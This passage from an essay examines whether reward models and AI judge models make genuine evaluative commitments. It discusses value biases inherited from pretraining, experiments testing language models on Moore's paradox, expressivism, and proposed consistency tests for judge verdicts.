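The researchers also report that models do not treat "best" as the inverse of "worst". This is only weak evidence of inconsistency, because a sensible person's ratings would not be exact opposites either. "Table" is a poor answer whether the question asks for the best or the worst, and "depends" is a fair answer to either. A stricter test would be to ask a judge model which of two answers is better and then which is worse. If it named the same answer both times, it would have contradicted itself, since calling one answer better implies that the other is worse.

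One-word replies are unlike the long answers that annotators usually compare, so these scores show what a model does where labels give it little guidance. In such cases, the scores may be shaped by the language model that the developer started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models and traced differences in the values they favoured to the underlying language models. A reward model may therefore have scored "freedom" above "love" without any annotator having expressed that preference.

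### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it often rains without a person knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a person who asserts something presents herself as believing it. Someone who says Moore's sentence openly denies the belief she has just presented herself as having, whereas a liar would hide that she lacks it. *Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) reports six experiments, with 600 participants, in which people judged such sentences more acceptable than plain contradictions.

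In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the paradox on twelve language models, eleven of them open-weight, plus Claude Haiku 5.5. The models read that someone called Robin had sincerely said, for instance, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and had to decide whether this made sense. Like people, the models generally ranked such sentences below ordinary ones and above contradictions like "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

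Paraphrasing the sentence did not make it more acceptable to any family of models, so they weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. They also evidently distinguished asserting from reciting. When Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added a comment of her own, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. Ordinary sentences gained only 6 and 15 points.

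The researchers then tested whether this rested on an understanding of speakers. They described situations and had each model rate what Robin would say. In one type of situation, Robin has good evidence for something but can't bring herself to believe it. For example, she has seen the safety reports for a glass walkway but still expects it to give way. Most models expected her to say that the walkway wasn't safe, and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when given that sentence and asked what situation Robin might be in, the same models often accepted this type of situation, even though they had ruled out the sentence for it.

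With reasoning switched on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin would not have said the sentence. Some models' written reasoning named Moore more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences instead of a requirement on speakers. People might show some of the same mismatch, since making sense of an odd remark takes more charity than predicting one. But the result suggests that a model can learn the rule about assertion without applying it consistently.

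An evaluative version would start with two sentences:

1. "Answer A is better, but I don't believe that it is."
2. "Answer A is better, but I don't favour it."

Cognitivists expect a clash in the first, and expressivists should expect one in the second. Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, uses the second prediction to argue against expressivism. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in the way that an ordinary assertion expresses belief, then calling something wrong while denying that one disapproves of it should sound as absurd as Moore's sentence. Woods argues that it does not. *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies* reports that people found such sentences largely unacceptable, though less so than Moore's. This gives expressivists some support, but not the exact parallel that Woods asks of them.

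A researcher could have models rate both sentences, first as an annotator's own opinion and then as her report of what the guidelines favour. The clash should weaken in the second case, where her judgment is detached. This would still test only what models have learned about other speakers. To test a judge model's own verdicts, the researcher could ask it to compare A and B, then ask in a separate conversation which answer it believes is better and which it would give the writer. A judge that regularly chose A in the comparison and B in the other two would be giving answers that conflict in the way Moore's sentence does, even if it had never produced such a sentence.

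A conventional reward model can't take this test, because it makes no statements about what it believes. It could score a text containing Moore's sentence, but a low score might mean only that annotators dislike texts that sound confused.

### What steadiness can prove

Steadiness alone proves little about a reward model, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is steady too.

Failures are more informative, but different failures are evidence about different things. If a verdict flips when only the wording or the order changes, that is evidence against an attitude, because something other than the merits of the two answers decided it. Occasional flips between close answers are weaker evidence, since a person with a slight preference would also waver. A cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) counts against a single settled ranking, but the judge could still have several standards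 or none.

The results on jargon and lists are mainly evidence that reward models are inaccurate, measured by what people prefer. A reward model that raises its score for every piece of jargon has bad taste by most people's standards, but it is consistent. If a taste is just a stable tendency to rank, this model has a better claim to making evaluations than one that agrees with people more often but changes its ranking with every paraphrase. If an evaluation must rest on reasons, the model is inaccurate and also has a weak claim to making evaluations, since jargon is not a reason to send a story to a magazine or to hold it back.

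The most convincing positive evidence would be a verdict that changes when relevant features of a text change and otherwise stays the same. A developer could rewrite the short story in many ways that leave its ending dependent on a coincidence, then in many ways that repair the ending, and check whether the model's verdict depends only on whether the ending is repaired. A model that passed would have something that works like a standard, at least for endings. A cognitivist could reasonably take that as a sign of belief, but Ayer would still ask whether the model feels anything.

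Testing whether a model's evaluations hold steady doesn't settle whether it makes evaluative commitments. A newspaper critic who praises a novel one day and condemns it the next has to answer for both verdicts, like the witness who changed her story about the car. The critic is answerable because of her position and the practice of holding critics to what they publish.

How people respond to a failed test is therefore better evidence of whether a model makes evaluative commitments than the test result is. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrain their reward models, *reWordBench* changes the training procedure, and *Voting with the Graph* removes cyclical verdicts from the data. All three treat inconsistency as a fault to repair. A developer could instead show a judge model two of its conflicting verdicts, require it to withdraw one and give a reason, and hold its later verdicts to that decision.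 None of the studies here describes anyone doing this.
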